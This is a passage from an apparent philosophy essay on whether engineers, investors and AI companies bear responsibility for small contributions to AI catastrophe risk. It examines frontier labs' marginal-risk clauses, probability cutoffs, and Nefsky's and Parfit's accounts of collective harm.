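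The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous attempts and the rival's stop 90%, OpenAI could let its figure fall to 91% and still be more protective, although nine times as many attempts would get through. The requirement that overall risk must not rise meaningfully is more important, but it judges each reduction by the risk that reduction adds, so a series of small reductions could each pass.

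OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether a new system has enough protection. A rival's release could therefore affect a decision without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements or announcing a change.

OpenAI later published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements, including California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It kept the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The clause on marginal risk can relax only these voluntary practices, since a rival's carelessness doesn't release a company from its legal duties. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI also said it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached the Critical level.

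### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic made a much firmer promise. If a new model in training was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put the required protections in place in time.

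However, in a footnote to the same policy, Anthropic had already said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", which is almost word for word the no-difference excuse. Anthropic added that it would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and urge the US government to regulate.

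Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes a general promise to pause when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic now commits to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace large teams of top researchers or dramatically speed up their work.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

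Neither commitment applies if a competitor is close behind and can't show that its models are safe. One such competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment. If each of four close rivals independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 41% of the time. Two equally matched companies with this policy could also both go ahead, each because the other was unsafe, since the policy would allow them to stop but not commit them to it.

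Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the risk depends on all developers together. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

It also found that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for action by governments and other companies. Governments had also been slow to act on AI safety. And the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites, for example, the research organisation RAND's view that nobody can yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

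If Anthropic can't build the necessary protections alone, that explains why it can't promise to have them, but it doesn't justify going ahead without them. The old policy dealt with the same difficulty by requiring a pause. To justify dropping that requirement, Anthropic needs its main argument, that the world would be more dangerous if it stopped. The race example shows that this can be true of a company that is substantially more careful than its rivals, provided it doesn't make them hurry too much.

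In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. In the policy's 8 July version, the company went slightly further, writing that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when neither commitment applies. That version keeps the limit based on a significant lead.

Anthropic has also put conditions on its use of the marginal-risk argument. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic briefs on risks. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks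 in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited. That partly answers Krueger's worry that companies will mention the small risk they add without disclosing how large the total is.

The weakest part of these conditions is the definition of the argument. Anthropic defines it as the claim that its systems' risks are relatively lower in view of the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. But rivals could avoid some of those risks, and how hard they try may depend on what Anthropic does. The conditions require a comparison with competitors' capabilities and safeguards, but not an estimate of how Anthropic's progress changes competitors' behaviour. In the earlier example, a perfectly safe newcomer made its rivals hurry. An analysis that held the rivals' risk fixed would find that the newcomer added no risk, when it actually added 1.9 percentage points.

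Anthropic can hardly deny such influence, since it credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. Dropping its promise to pause may help to lower their standards if making the promise helped to raise them. Under OpenAI's clause, for example, if Anthropic released a High-capability model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements until they were only slightly stricter than Anthropic's, as long as it judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

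## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

An AI company added about 1 in 1,600 to the risk even when its rivals were very reckless, but an engineer or investor adds far less. The 3,200 expected deaths from a year of the engineer's work are equivalent to a 1 in 2.5 million chance of causing the catastrophe, and the investor's 96 expected deaths to a chance of about 1 in 80 million. Both could accept these figures and still deny that anyone has to act on such a small chance.

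### Pascal's mugging

The best argument for ignoring tiny chances comes from cases in which taking them seriously looks foolish. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses one such case, Pascal's mugging, which Nick Bostrom published in 2009. A stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. You are almost certain that he is lying, but if you give his story any chance, he can keep raising the offer until paying him has the higher expected value. Giving the story a probability of zero doesn't solve the problem, at least on the standard Bayesian view of evidence, because no later evidence could then raise that probability, even a trip to the Seventh Dimension and back.

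Philosophers call the view behind this result fanaticism. It holds that however good a certain outcome is, and however tiny the chance of winning a prize instead, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) rejects fanaticism because people who follow it can needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". He proposes treating very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to the eighteenth century, and Kosonen reports that its defenders have chosen very different cutoffs.

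| Proposed by | Cutoff | Where it comes from | A year of the engineer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies within a day | Below the cutoff |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | How much likelier a man of 47 is to die within a day than a man of 37 | Below the cutoff |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | The chance of tossing about 50 tails in a row | 800 million times the cutoff |

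Monton's own cutoff is too low to help the engineer, since it would excuse only about a hundredth of a second of her work. It would excuse about four cents of the investor's money. Monton does think that people may choose their own cutoff within reason, so the engineer could adopt Condorcet's instead. But Lewis (2023) points out in "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian" that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or act to prevent them. The engineer reaches one in a million after two and a half years of work.

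She also doesn't need fanaticism to get a large expected harm. The stranger can make his prize as big as he likes, but her figure counts only the 8 billion people now alive. Her case would look more like a mugging if the figure included future generations. Kosonen cites an estimate of 10²⁴ expected future lives, which would make even a one in a quintillion chance of extinction as bad as a million deaths.

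Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for ignoring small chances, which is that evidence is often too coarse to determine them. The engineer's figure is rough, but she reached it by multiplying quantities that people can at least argue about, such as her share of the workforce and the value of an extra year of preparation. The possibility that the result is ten times too high or too low is no reason to replace it with zero.

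### A drive for pleasure

A contributor might take small chances into account and still find that they rarely matter. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, raises this worry using the example of Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays for fun. If her drive pushes emissions over a threshold, other people's emissions would usually have done so a fraction of a second later. Broome would answer that even this difference in timing can change the weather, but Nefsky thinks such changes are as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one. She concludes that the drive could otherwise do harm only if global emissions happened to peak exactly at a threshold. The chance of that may be too small for the expected harm to outweigh the pleasure of the drive.

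If the expected harm is instead large enough to make the drive wrong, Nefsky argues, then it is also wrong for Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny apartment and hardly ever drives, to take her old Toyota to the woods for a hike. The two trips can produce the same emissions and give the same pleasure, so if expected value makes one wrong, it makes the other wrong too. Nefsky finds it implausible that Green does anything wrong, and thinks people should keep their emissions low enough over time, which leaves room for an occasional drive.

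The first half of this dilemma hardly helps the engineer. Her salary and her interest in the work would have to outweigh 3,200 expected deaths, or three if the estimate were a thousand times too high. The second half is more awkward for her critics. On the same figures, a programmer who spends one afternoon helping a friend at an AI company adds about six expected deaths, yet few people would call this a serious wrong. Nefsky would probably say that the chance, less than one in a billion, is too small for morality to forbid an isolated favour. A defender of expected value has to reply that six expected deaths are just as bad however small the probability behind them, and that the favour seems innocent only because people have no intuitive grasp of such numbers.

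Nefsky has also argued that expected value permits harmful acts that bring small benefits. In her version of the Harmless Torturers, each torturer gets a back massage for helping to torture a single victim, so each seems to act acceptably. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) replies that if every massage outweighs the pain that torturer adds, the torturers together gain more than the victim loses. Nefsky's case may be a good objection to adding up benefits across people, but it doesn't show that small effects are negligible.

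### Ten million people with the same cutoff

Suppose that 10 million people each take a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a disaster, independently of one another. With Buffon's cutoff or Condorcet's, every one of them may ignore it. The chance that at least one of them causes the disaster is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

Everyone has followed the rule correctly, and the disaster will probably happen.

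Kosonen gives a similar case in which an asteroid is heading for Earth. Many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it, and if enough of them fire, one will almost certainly succeed. Firing has a small downside. If every operator ignores chances below some cutoff, each will avoid that downside by not firing, and the asteroid will hit. The expected-difference reply was supposed to solve problems like this, but Kosonen points out that it can't for anyone who treats the relevant chances as zero.

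The calculation depends on the chances being independent. If 10 million people all pay Pascal's mugger, they are hardly more likely to receive their happy days than one person is, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. AI risk may be similar in that advanced AI is either dangerous or not, whoever builds it, but the engineer has accepted a 10% chance that it leads to catastrophe, which is far above any cutoff. Her own chance is small because she is one of thousands of people doing the work, and chances that are small for this reason do add up. If all 10,000 technical staff stopped for a year and progress stopped with them, the earlier assumptions imply that the risk would fall by one percentage point, which is 100 times Buffon's cutoff.

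### Applying the cutoff to the group

A defender of cutoffs could respond by adding up related chances before comparing the total with the cutoff. Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith do this for one person's repeated choices. This makes sense, because a man who faced Buffon's 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day for thirty years would have about a two in three chance of dying in that time. But adding up the engineer's own years isn't enough. She would reach Condorcet's cutoff after 17 years and Buffon's after 250.

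So the sum has to include other people, a requirement Kosonen calls Collective Difference-Making. Under one version, nobody may ignore their own small chance if the total for everyone facing such choices is above the cutoff. This prevents the 63% disaster, but it also removes the engineer's excuse. The total for AI development is 10%, so she has to count her 4 in 10 million, which again gives 3,200 expected deaths. The cutoff would excuse her only if AI development as a whole carried a negligible risk, in which case she would hardly need an excuse.

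She might try to keep the excuse by counting only a smaller group. A team of 50 engineers adds a risk of 1 in 50,000, which is below Buffon's cutoff. But if all 200 teams reason this way, the same problem returns with teams in place of individuals. Kosonen shows that any limit on the group has this effect, even one that leaves out distant aliens who face asteroids of their own. Kosonen admits that including everyone also has a strange consequence, because what a person may ignore then depends on how many strangers face similar choices. That seems less strange in AI, where the strangers are adding to the same risk.

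In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) develop this difficulty into a dilemma for any cutoff below which risks count as too small to consider. They first argue that no single number can suit every situation. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death might seem negligible in a population of 100, but among 10²⁰ people, even a one in a trillion risk for each would mean 100 million deaths. The cutoff must therefore depend on who is exposed, and the decision-maker has to choose between judging each small group separately and judging everyone at once. If regulators judge small groups separately, they can ignore the risk in every group even though somebody in the whole population is almost certain to die. If they judge everyone at once, then to approve one chemical they must foresee its effects on future people, together with those of every other chemical that may come into use,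 which no ordinary person can do.

The second half of the dilemma is less of a problem in AI. Nobody can calculate the total risk precisely, but the engineer only needs to know whether it is above the cutoff, and an estimate of 0.1% would settle that as well as one of 10%.

The philosopher Martin Smith tries to avoid these problems by ignoring possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal, whatever their probability. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) also reject this version in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, and Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Even if Smith is right, his version doesn't seem to let the engineer ignore the possibility that she makes AI arrive sooner. That outcome wouldn't be abnormal, because the company pays her to bring it about.

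### Unlikely outcomes and unlikely differences

Some cutoffs wouldn't excuse the engineer even if everyone applied them individually. Suppose she follows a rule of ignoring unlikely outcomes, and a catastrophe has a 10% chance if she stays out and a 10.00004% chance if she takes the job. The catastrophe isn't unlikely in either case, so under this rule she must still count the increase of 0.00004 percentage points.

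She needs a rule that lets her ignore differences her choice is unlikely to make. There are three possibilities: the catastrophe happens whatever she does, it happens only if she takes the job, or it doesn't happen either way. The second has a probability of 4 in 10 million, so under this rule she would ignore it and conclude that her choice changes nothing.

Kosonen objects that this way of sorting is arbitrary. We could instead list every hour of the next century in which the catastrophe might begin. A 10% risk spread evenly over those hours is about 1 in 9 million per hour, so people following the rule would ignore the whole danger. Sorting possibilities by how good or bad their results are is less arbitrary, but it can lead people to choose an option that is never better and sometimes worse. Kosonen's example compares two space programmes, where humanity otherwise has a billion years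 left and the cutoff for ignoring probabilities is just above 2%.

| | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of two billion years | 3% | 4% |
| Chance of five billion years | 2% | 1% |
| Value after ignoring the five billion years | 1.03 | 1.04 |

In her example, the programmes differ only in one event with a 1% probability, in which humanity gets five billion years under the first and two under the second. The first programme is plainly better, but the rule ranks the second higher because it ignores the first programme's 2% chance of five billion years.

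Lundgren and Stefánsson give a more everyday example. Two playground paints are equally good, except that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. If that risk is below the cutoff, the rule treats the paints as equal, which is clearly wrong. Using small probabilities to break ties would fix this, but someone following the rule would still choose the riskier paint to save a penny.

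### Thornley's distinction

Critics sometimes call AI safety work a Pascal's mugging, which gives the people who do it their own reason to care about tiny chances. A common answer is that the chance of catastrophe is high. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) argues that this answer misses the point because the relevant chance is that one's own action changes the outcome.

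He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley promises to make it land on heaven if you hand over your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay, because the chance that the stranger can affect the coin is tiny. In the same way, a 10% chance of AI catastrophe doesn't show that a safety researcher has more than a tiny chance of preventing it, or that an engineer has more than a tiny chance of causing it.

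Thornley nevertheless thinks the individual's chance is high enough to matter. He argues that things are still unsettled, and he reckons that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. An engineer at one of those companies is usually closer than that, so if such closeness is a good reason to believe that safety work can help, it is also a reason to believe that her work can do harm.

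In the LessWrong discussion of Thornley's post, one reader said that people usually mention the high risk when discussing what governments should do. Someone replied that if the risk is high, a government probably has a good chance of reducing it, but that it is much too doubtful to assume the same of an individual. Another reader argued that the worry about Pascal's mugging fails when many small actions add up to a large change in the risk. This is Kosonen's collective argument applied to preventing harm, and it applies equally well to causing harm.

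### The same cutoff for benefits and harms

This suggests that anyone who believes their own safety work matters in expectation can't consistently dismiss an equally small chance of harm from capability work. On the earlier figures, a year of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4 in a million, and its side effects on capability raise it by 2 in 10 million. A researcher with a cutoff of one in a million would count all of the benefit and none of the harm. That cutoff looks suspiciously convenient, and it no longer excludes the harm if she considers five years at once, because the harm then reaches one in a million. She doesn't need a cutoff anyway, because the benefit far outweighs the harm when she counts both.

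Someone can pass the test by ignoring small chances of both harm and benefit. An engineer who thinks her capability work is too small to matter can consistently think the same about safety research and her vote. She could also do safety work for a reason that doesn't depend on its expected effect, such as a promise to a colleague.

The test is harder for an engineer who works on capability and gives $10,000 a year to AI safety because it may save lives. Kosonen puts the chance that such a gift prevents a catastrophe at 1 in 10 billion, assuming that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of a 0.1% risk. If the risk is 10%, as stipulated, the chance is 1 in 100 million. If that is large enough to justify her gift, she can't ignore the chance that her job causes a catastrophe, which is 40 times as large before any discount for replacement.

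## Helping to cause a harm without making a difference

Even if an engineer could ignore her tiny chance of making the difference between safety and catastrophe, she might still have a reason not to help cause a catastrophe. The excuse assumes, as Nefsky puts it in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, that nobody can make progress towards an outcome without being able to make a difference to it. She thinks this is false. Her 2017 paper *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* therefore disputes the excuse's moral premise without disputing its factual premise that one person's contribution makes a negligible difference.

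Her main example is Drops of Water, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Ten thousand men in the desert are suffering from intense thirst. Ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart. Someone will drive the cart into the desert and share the water equally. If everyone pours, each man gets a pint and his suffering ends. But a single pint gives each man only a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which seems too little to change how he feels.

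Some philosophers think people should give up their water because doing so expresses concern for the men. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, objects that a person could express the same concern by holding up a banner and keeping the pint. She thinks there is a similar problem with participation accounts, on which people should give because doing so makes them part of a group that does good. Unlike Barnett, Nefsky denies that some drops must make a difference, so she has to explain how a pint could help the men without making any difference to them.

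### When a cause is superfluous

On Nefsky's account, an act that could be part of the cause of an outcome could also help to bring it about if two things are possible when the person acts:

1. The outcome fails to occur, at least partly because too few people act in this way.
2. The outcome occurs, at least partly because enough people do.

Whether the act really does help depends on what happens next, but the person has a reason as soon as it could.

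In *The problem of collective impact*, Asker (2023) gives an example in which the first condition fails. People on a leaking ship are scooping out water with buckets. The ship also has infallible pumps that will start automatically just before it is too late. If the people scoop out enough water in time, each bucketful helps save the ship. But the pumps would have saved it anyway, so every bucketful is superfluous.

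Nefsky's example is a driver who puts money in a parking meter that someone has already paid until six, when parking becomes free. The police see a time later than six on the meter and don't give her a ticket, so her coins are part of the cause. But her coins are superfluous, because she could only get a ticket for something that more money wouldn't prevent, such as parking over the line.

A vote is different while the result is open. Nefsky describes people who voted for Hillary Clinton because they thought their votes would help put her in the White House, though they didn't imagine that the result would depend on them. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) argue in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* that if a candidate has a 50% chance of winning, a vote for her has a 50% chance of helping her win, even if its chance of deciding the election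 is only 1 in 60 million.

The engineer's work meets both conditions in the stipulated case. A catastrophe has a 10% chance, so it is neither certain nor impossible. If too few people do capability work, AI will advance more slowly and people may have time to make it safe. If enough people do it, AI may become dangerous before people make it safe, and her work will be part of the reason. On Nefsky's account, she has about a 10% chance of helping to cause a catastrophe, although a year of her work has only a 1 in 2.5 million chance of making the difference. She can't avoid this conclusion by showing that she is probably far from a threshold, because the account doesn't require one.

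### Asker's three tests

A 10% chance of helping to cause the harm sounds much worse than a 1 in 2.5 million chance of making the difference, but how much it should worry her depends on how strong a reason helping provides. Nefsky suggests that the reason is stronger when the outcome is more serious, when the act plays a larger part in causing it, and when the outcome is more open, meaning its probability is closer to 50%.

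Asker thinks this leaves Nefsky with the same problems she finds in other people's views. Asker uses Nefsky's criticisms of those views to draw up three tests for a general solution. The solution should give people a reason that a little pleasure or convenience can't outweigh, and it should do so in every relevant case. The reason should also be specifically a reason to do the kind of thing that would bring about the outcome if enough people did it.

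Asker illustrates the first two tests with factory farming. Farms might close because people stop buying chicken or because a law bans them. Even if sales fall, producers might survive by finding new markets or cheaper methods. A person who gives up one chicken therefore has a small chance of playing a small part in the result, and her enjoyment of the meal might outweigh that. Nefsky makes the same complaint about expected value.

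One could answer that every contribution makes some progress, and that making progress is a strong reason in itself. Asker replies that a defender of expected value could also say that any chance of making a difference, however small, is a strong reason in itself. Nefsky would need to explain why progress that changes nothing should count for so much more than such a chance.

This objection is weaker in the engineer's case. Giving up chicken is only one way to close factory farms, but an AI catastrophe can't happen unless somebody does capability work. The harm is also much greater. Still, she is only one of 10,000 people doing that work, and we can't tell from Nefsky's three factors whether her part in so large a harm outweighs her interest in her career.

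Nefsky doesn't claim that the reason is always decisive. She thinks the duty not to help cause such harms is "imperfect", meaning that a person must refrain only enough of the time, so she allows an occasional drive for pleasure. That allowance wouldn't excuse someone who does capability work full time for ten years.

### What kind of act counts

The third test raises a more technical problem, because Nefsky's conditions refer to acts of a certain kind, and whether an act meets them depends on how one describes the kind. If the kind is "pouring water into the cart", someone who pours in a single drop has done an act of that kind. But if all 10,000 people gave only a drop, each man would receive just one drop and be as thirsty as before. Asker concludes that the reason Nefsky identifies isn't specifically a reason to do what would relieve the men. A narrower description, such as "pouring in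 exactly a pint", would make pouring in nine tenths of a pint a different kind of act.

Asker admits that the problem mostly disappears if larger contributions give stronger reasons, and Nefsky seems to accept this. According to Nye and colleagues, Nefsky considers adding such a rule to a rival account and approves of it, as long as the contribution isn't superfluous.

Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, finds cases that this rule doesn't solve. Suppose one person's container holds a pint of sand. If the relevant kind of act is "pouring one's pint into the cart", he has a reason to add the sand. Nefsky advises choosing the more specific description, "pouring a pint of water". But that advice fails for the owner of an old steam car that burns fossil fuel. There are too few such cars to affect the climate, so under the most specific description his driving can't help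 to cause climate change, though it plainly contributes as much as anyone else's driving.

Gunnemyr thinks the right description is the one that picks out the acts that contribute to the outcome. But using this test requires already knowing what contributing is, which is what Nefsky set out to explain. The engineer could exploit the same gap by describing her job as "removing duplicates from one company's training data", since no catastrophe will fail to happen merely because too few people do that. But her case is like the steam car example, because her work adds to AI capability in the same way as work that goes by other names.

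### Mechanisms and slippery floors

In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo doubts that helping gives people a reason to act if it makes no difference. He replaces the other 9,999 people in Drops of Water with one mechanism, which will release either 9,999 pints or nothing. It is as likely to release the water as the people were to give enough. Your pint will go unnoticed if it does and be useless if it doesn't, so adding it seems pointless. Yet Nefsky's account seems to give you the same reason to add it as in the original case, because the men may still go on suffering for lack of water.

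A defender could say that a mechanism doesn't act, so the men wouldn't be suffering because too few people *acted*. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 separate mechanisms, each holding one pint and each as likely to release it as the person it replaces was to add theirs. Your pint would play the same part as in the original case, but on this defence you would have no reason to add it, even if everyone else on Earth were in the desert and would die without enough water.

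This defence looks especially odd when applied to AI companies, where AI agents now do some of the research. An engineer's reason not to contribute would weaken each time an agent took over from a colleague, even though the work and the danger stayed the same. Nefsky's account would be more plausible if it counted all contributions, whoever or whatever made them. You would then have a reason to add your pint to those of the 9,999 mechanisms, which seems right, but the case with one mechanism would remain a problem.

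In Fanciullo's last case, by contrast, the other people don't intend to give, but the floor is so slippery that many of them may fall and spill their water into the cart. Spilling water still counts as adding it, so on Nefsky's account you have as much reason to pour as if they were generous. Fanciullo finds this less plausible, and suspects that your reason to pour depends on whether the others are willing to cooperate. He admits that this is only an appeal to intuition. The objection also does little to excuse the engineer, whose colleagues all intend to make AI more capable.

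### The night shift

Nye and colleagues agree with Nefsky that people's strongest reasons to contribute come from the chance to help, but disagree about what makes one act help more than another. They describe two poisoned people, one of whom needs one dart of antidote and the other two. Two rescuers have each just fired a dart, one at each victim, and you have the only dart left. Your dart would be enough on its own to save the first victim, but the second victim still needs it. The size of an act's part in producing a result can therefore be a poor guide to where help is useful.

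Nefsky's conditions explain that case, because the first victim is already certain to survive. Nye and colleagues' other case, in which you can help to organise a union on either the day shift or the night shift, is harder for her to explain.

| | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers needed | 3 | 4 |
| Other organisers | 3 if a childcare bill passes, otherwise none | 3 if you persuade them, otherwise none |
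| Chance of that | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a union if you join | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a union without you | 50% | 0 |

You should obviously choose the night shift. You can't affect the outcome on the day shift, because there will be enough organisers without you if the bill passes and too few even with you if it doesn't. But Nye and colleagues argue that Nefsky's factors don't favour either shift. The two unions matter equally, you would be one of four organisers in each successful effort, and each effort has a 50% chance of success and could fail for lack of organisers.

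Nefsky has never claimed that helping is the only reason people have, so she could say that the chance to make a difference is a further reason, which favours the night shift. But her view would still imply that you have a reason to join the day shift, where your help is certain to change nothing.

Nye and colleagues conclude that the strength of a reason to help must be proportional to the expected benefit of helping. They think Nefsky could accept this and keep the rest of her view. She could still say that a voter has a 50% chance of helping their candidate win, but she would have to add that the voter would help only to a tiny degree, which reflects how easily the vote could have been decisive.

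For the engineer, this version gives the same result as expected difference. She has a 10% chance of helping to cause a catastrophe, but to so small a degree that her reason is only as strong as 3,200 expected deaths would make it. She may find it easier to care about being part of the cause than about a 1 in 2.5 million chance, but the calculation is the same, with the same discounts for buffers and replacement. Nefsky's account goes beyond expected difference if she rejects proportionality, but it then has to explain why people should care about help they know to be useless.

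### Making an outcome more secure

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, think Fanciullo's cases are serious counterexamples to Nefsky's account, but they agree with Nefsky that everyone has a reason to pour. They argue from the principle that if a group brings about a worse result than it could have, at least one member failed to do what they had reason to do. So if nobody pours, at least one person had a reason to pour, and since everyone is in the same position, everyone had one.

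They propose, roughly, that a person has a reason to do whatever makes a good outcome more secure. An outcome that happens is more secure the further it is from not happening, and one that doesn't happen can still come closer to happening. Even if the men never get enough water, each pint brings their relief closer.

In one of their examples, you and Suzy are engineers at a nuclear power plant. You each notice a fault and press a button that can safely shut down the reactor by itself. Neither press makes a difference, given the other, but if neither of you had pressed, there would have been a disaster. Each press makes the safe outcome more secure, because with two presses a single failure would not cause the disaster.

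The same reasoning applies to the five AI companies, any one of which is enough to produce the full 10% risk. If there were only one, people could remove the risk by stopping it, but with five they have to stop them all. Each company makes the risk harder to remove, so it has a reason to stay out even though its expected effect on the size of the risk is zero.

However, Gunnemyr and Touborg deliberately leave open how strong such reasons are, so their proposal doesn't show whether a company's reason to stay out outweighs its reasons to go ahead. The proposal also seems to face the union objection. If you joined the day shift, you would bring a union closer or make it more secure, but your help would still be certain to make no difference.

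### Certain doom, a filled post and second-hand shares

If an engineer is right that AI is certain to kill everyone whatever people do, she can't help to cause the catastrophe in Nefsky's sense, just as the people with buckets can't help to save the ship. Asker notes that Nefsky doesn't mean her account to cover inevitable harms. But both conditions still hold if the chance of catastrophe is 95%. Nefsky suggests that the reason not to contribute gets weaker as the chance moves away from 50%. Asker is less sure, at least when an outcome is nearly certain *because* so many people are contributing, since each contribution is then very likely to be part of the cause.

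The engineer's belief that a catastrophe is unavoidable also needs to be well founded. If the catastrophe is avoidable, she could help to cause it whatever she believes. Asker argues that people can't acquire strong reasons just by forming baseless beliefs about what their acts can achieve. Baseless despair doesn't seem to remove such reasons either.

Even certain doom may leave its date open. A year of the engineer's work brought AI forward by about 21 minutes, or 0.00004 of a year. If everyone dies that much sooner, the total loss is

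0.00004 × 8 billion = 320,000 years of life,

leaving aside any benefits AI brings first. Here she makes a real difference, and the excuse fails without any help from Nefsky.

A fully replaceable worker is in almost the opposite position, because the catastrophe is still avoidable but her refusal can't help to avoid it. If she takes the job, her work may be part of what causes a catastrophe that a lack of capability work could have prevented. Nefsky's conditions therefore seem to hold, and she has a reason not to take it. But if she refuses, an equally good candidate does the same work, so the account gives her a reason to do something as useless as joining the day shift. This is where Nefsky's account differs most from expected difference, and where Nye and colleagues' objection is strongest. The security account may do better here, because the work depends on the other candidate turning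 up if she refuses but not if she accepts. In practice replacement is seldom complete, so her choice usually makes an expected difference too.

It is unclear whether an investor who buys existing shares contributes at all, because the company gets none of her $1 million. Her purchase counts if the relevant kind of act is "investing in AI", but a description that broad can include acts that don't help, as "pouring one's pint into the cart" included the pint of sand. If the kind of act is "giving money to AI companies", her purchase doesn't count. She still has an indirect effect, because people are more willing to buy new shares if they expect to be able to sell them later, and AI companies would find it harder to raise money if nobody would buy existing ones. Her purchase could therefore help in Nefsky's sense, but only slightly, since even widespread divestment would barely raise the companies'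 cost of capital. She has a much weaker reason to refuse than someone whose $1 million goes straight to the company.

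## Taking part in a harm that many cause together

On Nefsky's account, the engineer has a reason not to contribute to a catastrophe only if her contribution could help bring it about. A participation account drops this condition, so she has a reason not to do her part simply because she belongs to a group that together causes harm. Its defenders have to explain who belongs to the group and why belonging should matter to someone whose act changes nothing.

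### Two shots at once

Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each shooter can say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit (1984) replies in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act alone harms nobody.

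The set needs a limit, or it could include an uninvolved bystander. Parfit counts only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes the bystander, because the man would have lived if the two gunmen had not fired.

This limit works well for the five AI companies, each of which is enough on its own to produce the full 10% risk. The risk would remain if four closed, so the smallest group that could remove it by closing is all five, and every company belongs to that group.

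The limit works less well for engineers. If 10,000 people contribute and the risk jumps at the 6,000th contribution, any 4,001 of them could have kept the total below the threshold by refusing. There are therefore many smallest groups, and nothing determines which one counts. The problem is worse with the Harmless Torturers. If 999 refuse and one presses, the victim feels nothing, so any one torturer can be left out of the group that could have prevented the pain. Nefsky notes that Parfit later admitted that his principles for defining the group excluded the acts he wanted to cover.

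In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) gave up the idea altogether. He now thought that the gunmen together acted wrongly but that, judged by what actually happened, neither acted wrongly individually. Whether each deserves blame depends on what he had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, each believed he was shortening a life. If they had agreed that both would shoot, each made the other more likely to shoot by agreeing.

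When an AI company announces that it will carry on because its rivals will, it may make them more determined to carry on too, even if the companies have no agreement.

Parfit also asks whether it matters that the other causes are people. A torturer's nephew finds the machine already turned halfway up, either because half the torturers have pressed their buttons or because lightning caused a short circuit. Pressing his own button would have the same effect on the victims in both cases, and Parfit thinks the objection to it is also the same. If he is right, belonging to a group adds nothing to the case against an act. Someone who thinks participation itself matters morally could reply that the nephew can side with other torturers only in the first case.

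### A necessary part of a sufficient set

Overdetermination is also a problem for lawyers, who often ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré pointed out that this question fails to identify either cause when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. A better test counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. In *Participation and Degrees*, Wieland (2021) associates this test with Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees and mentions it as one way to decide who belongs to a harming group.

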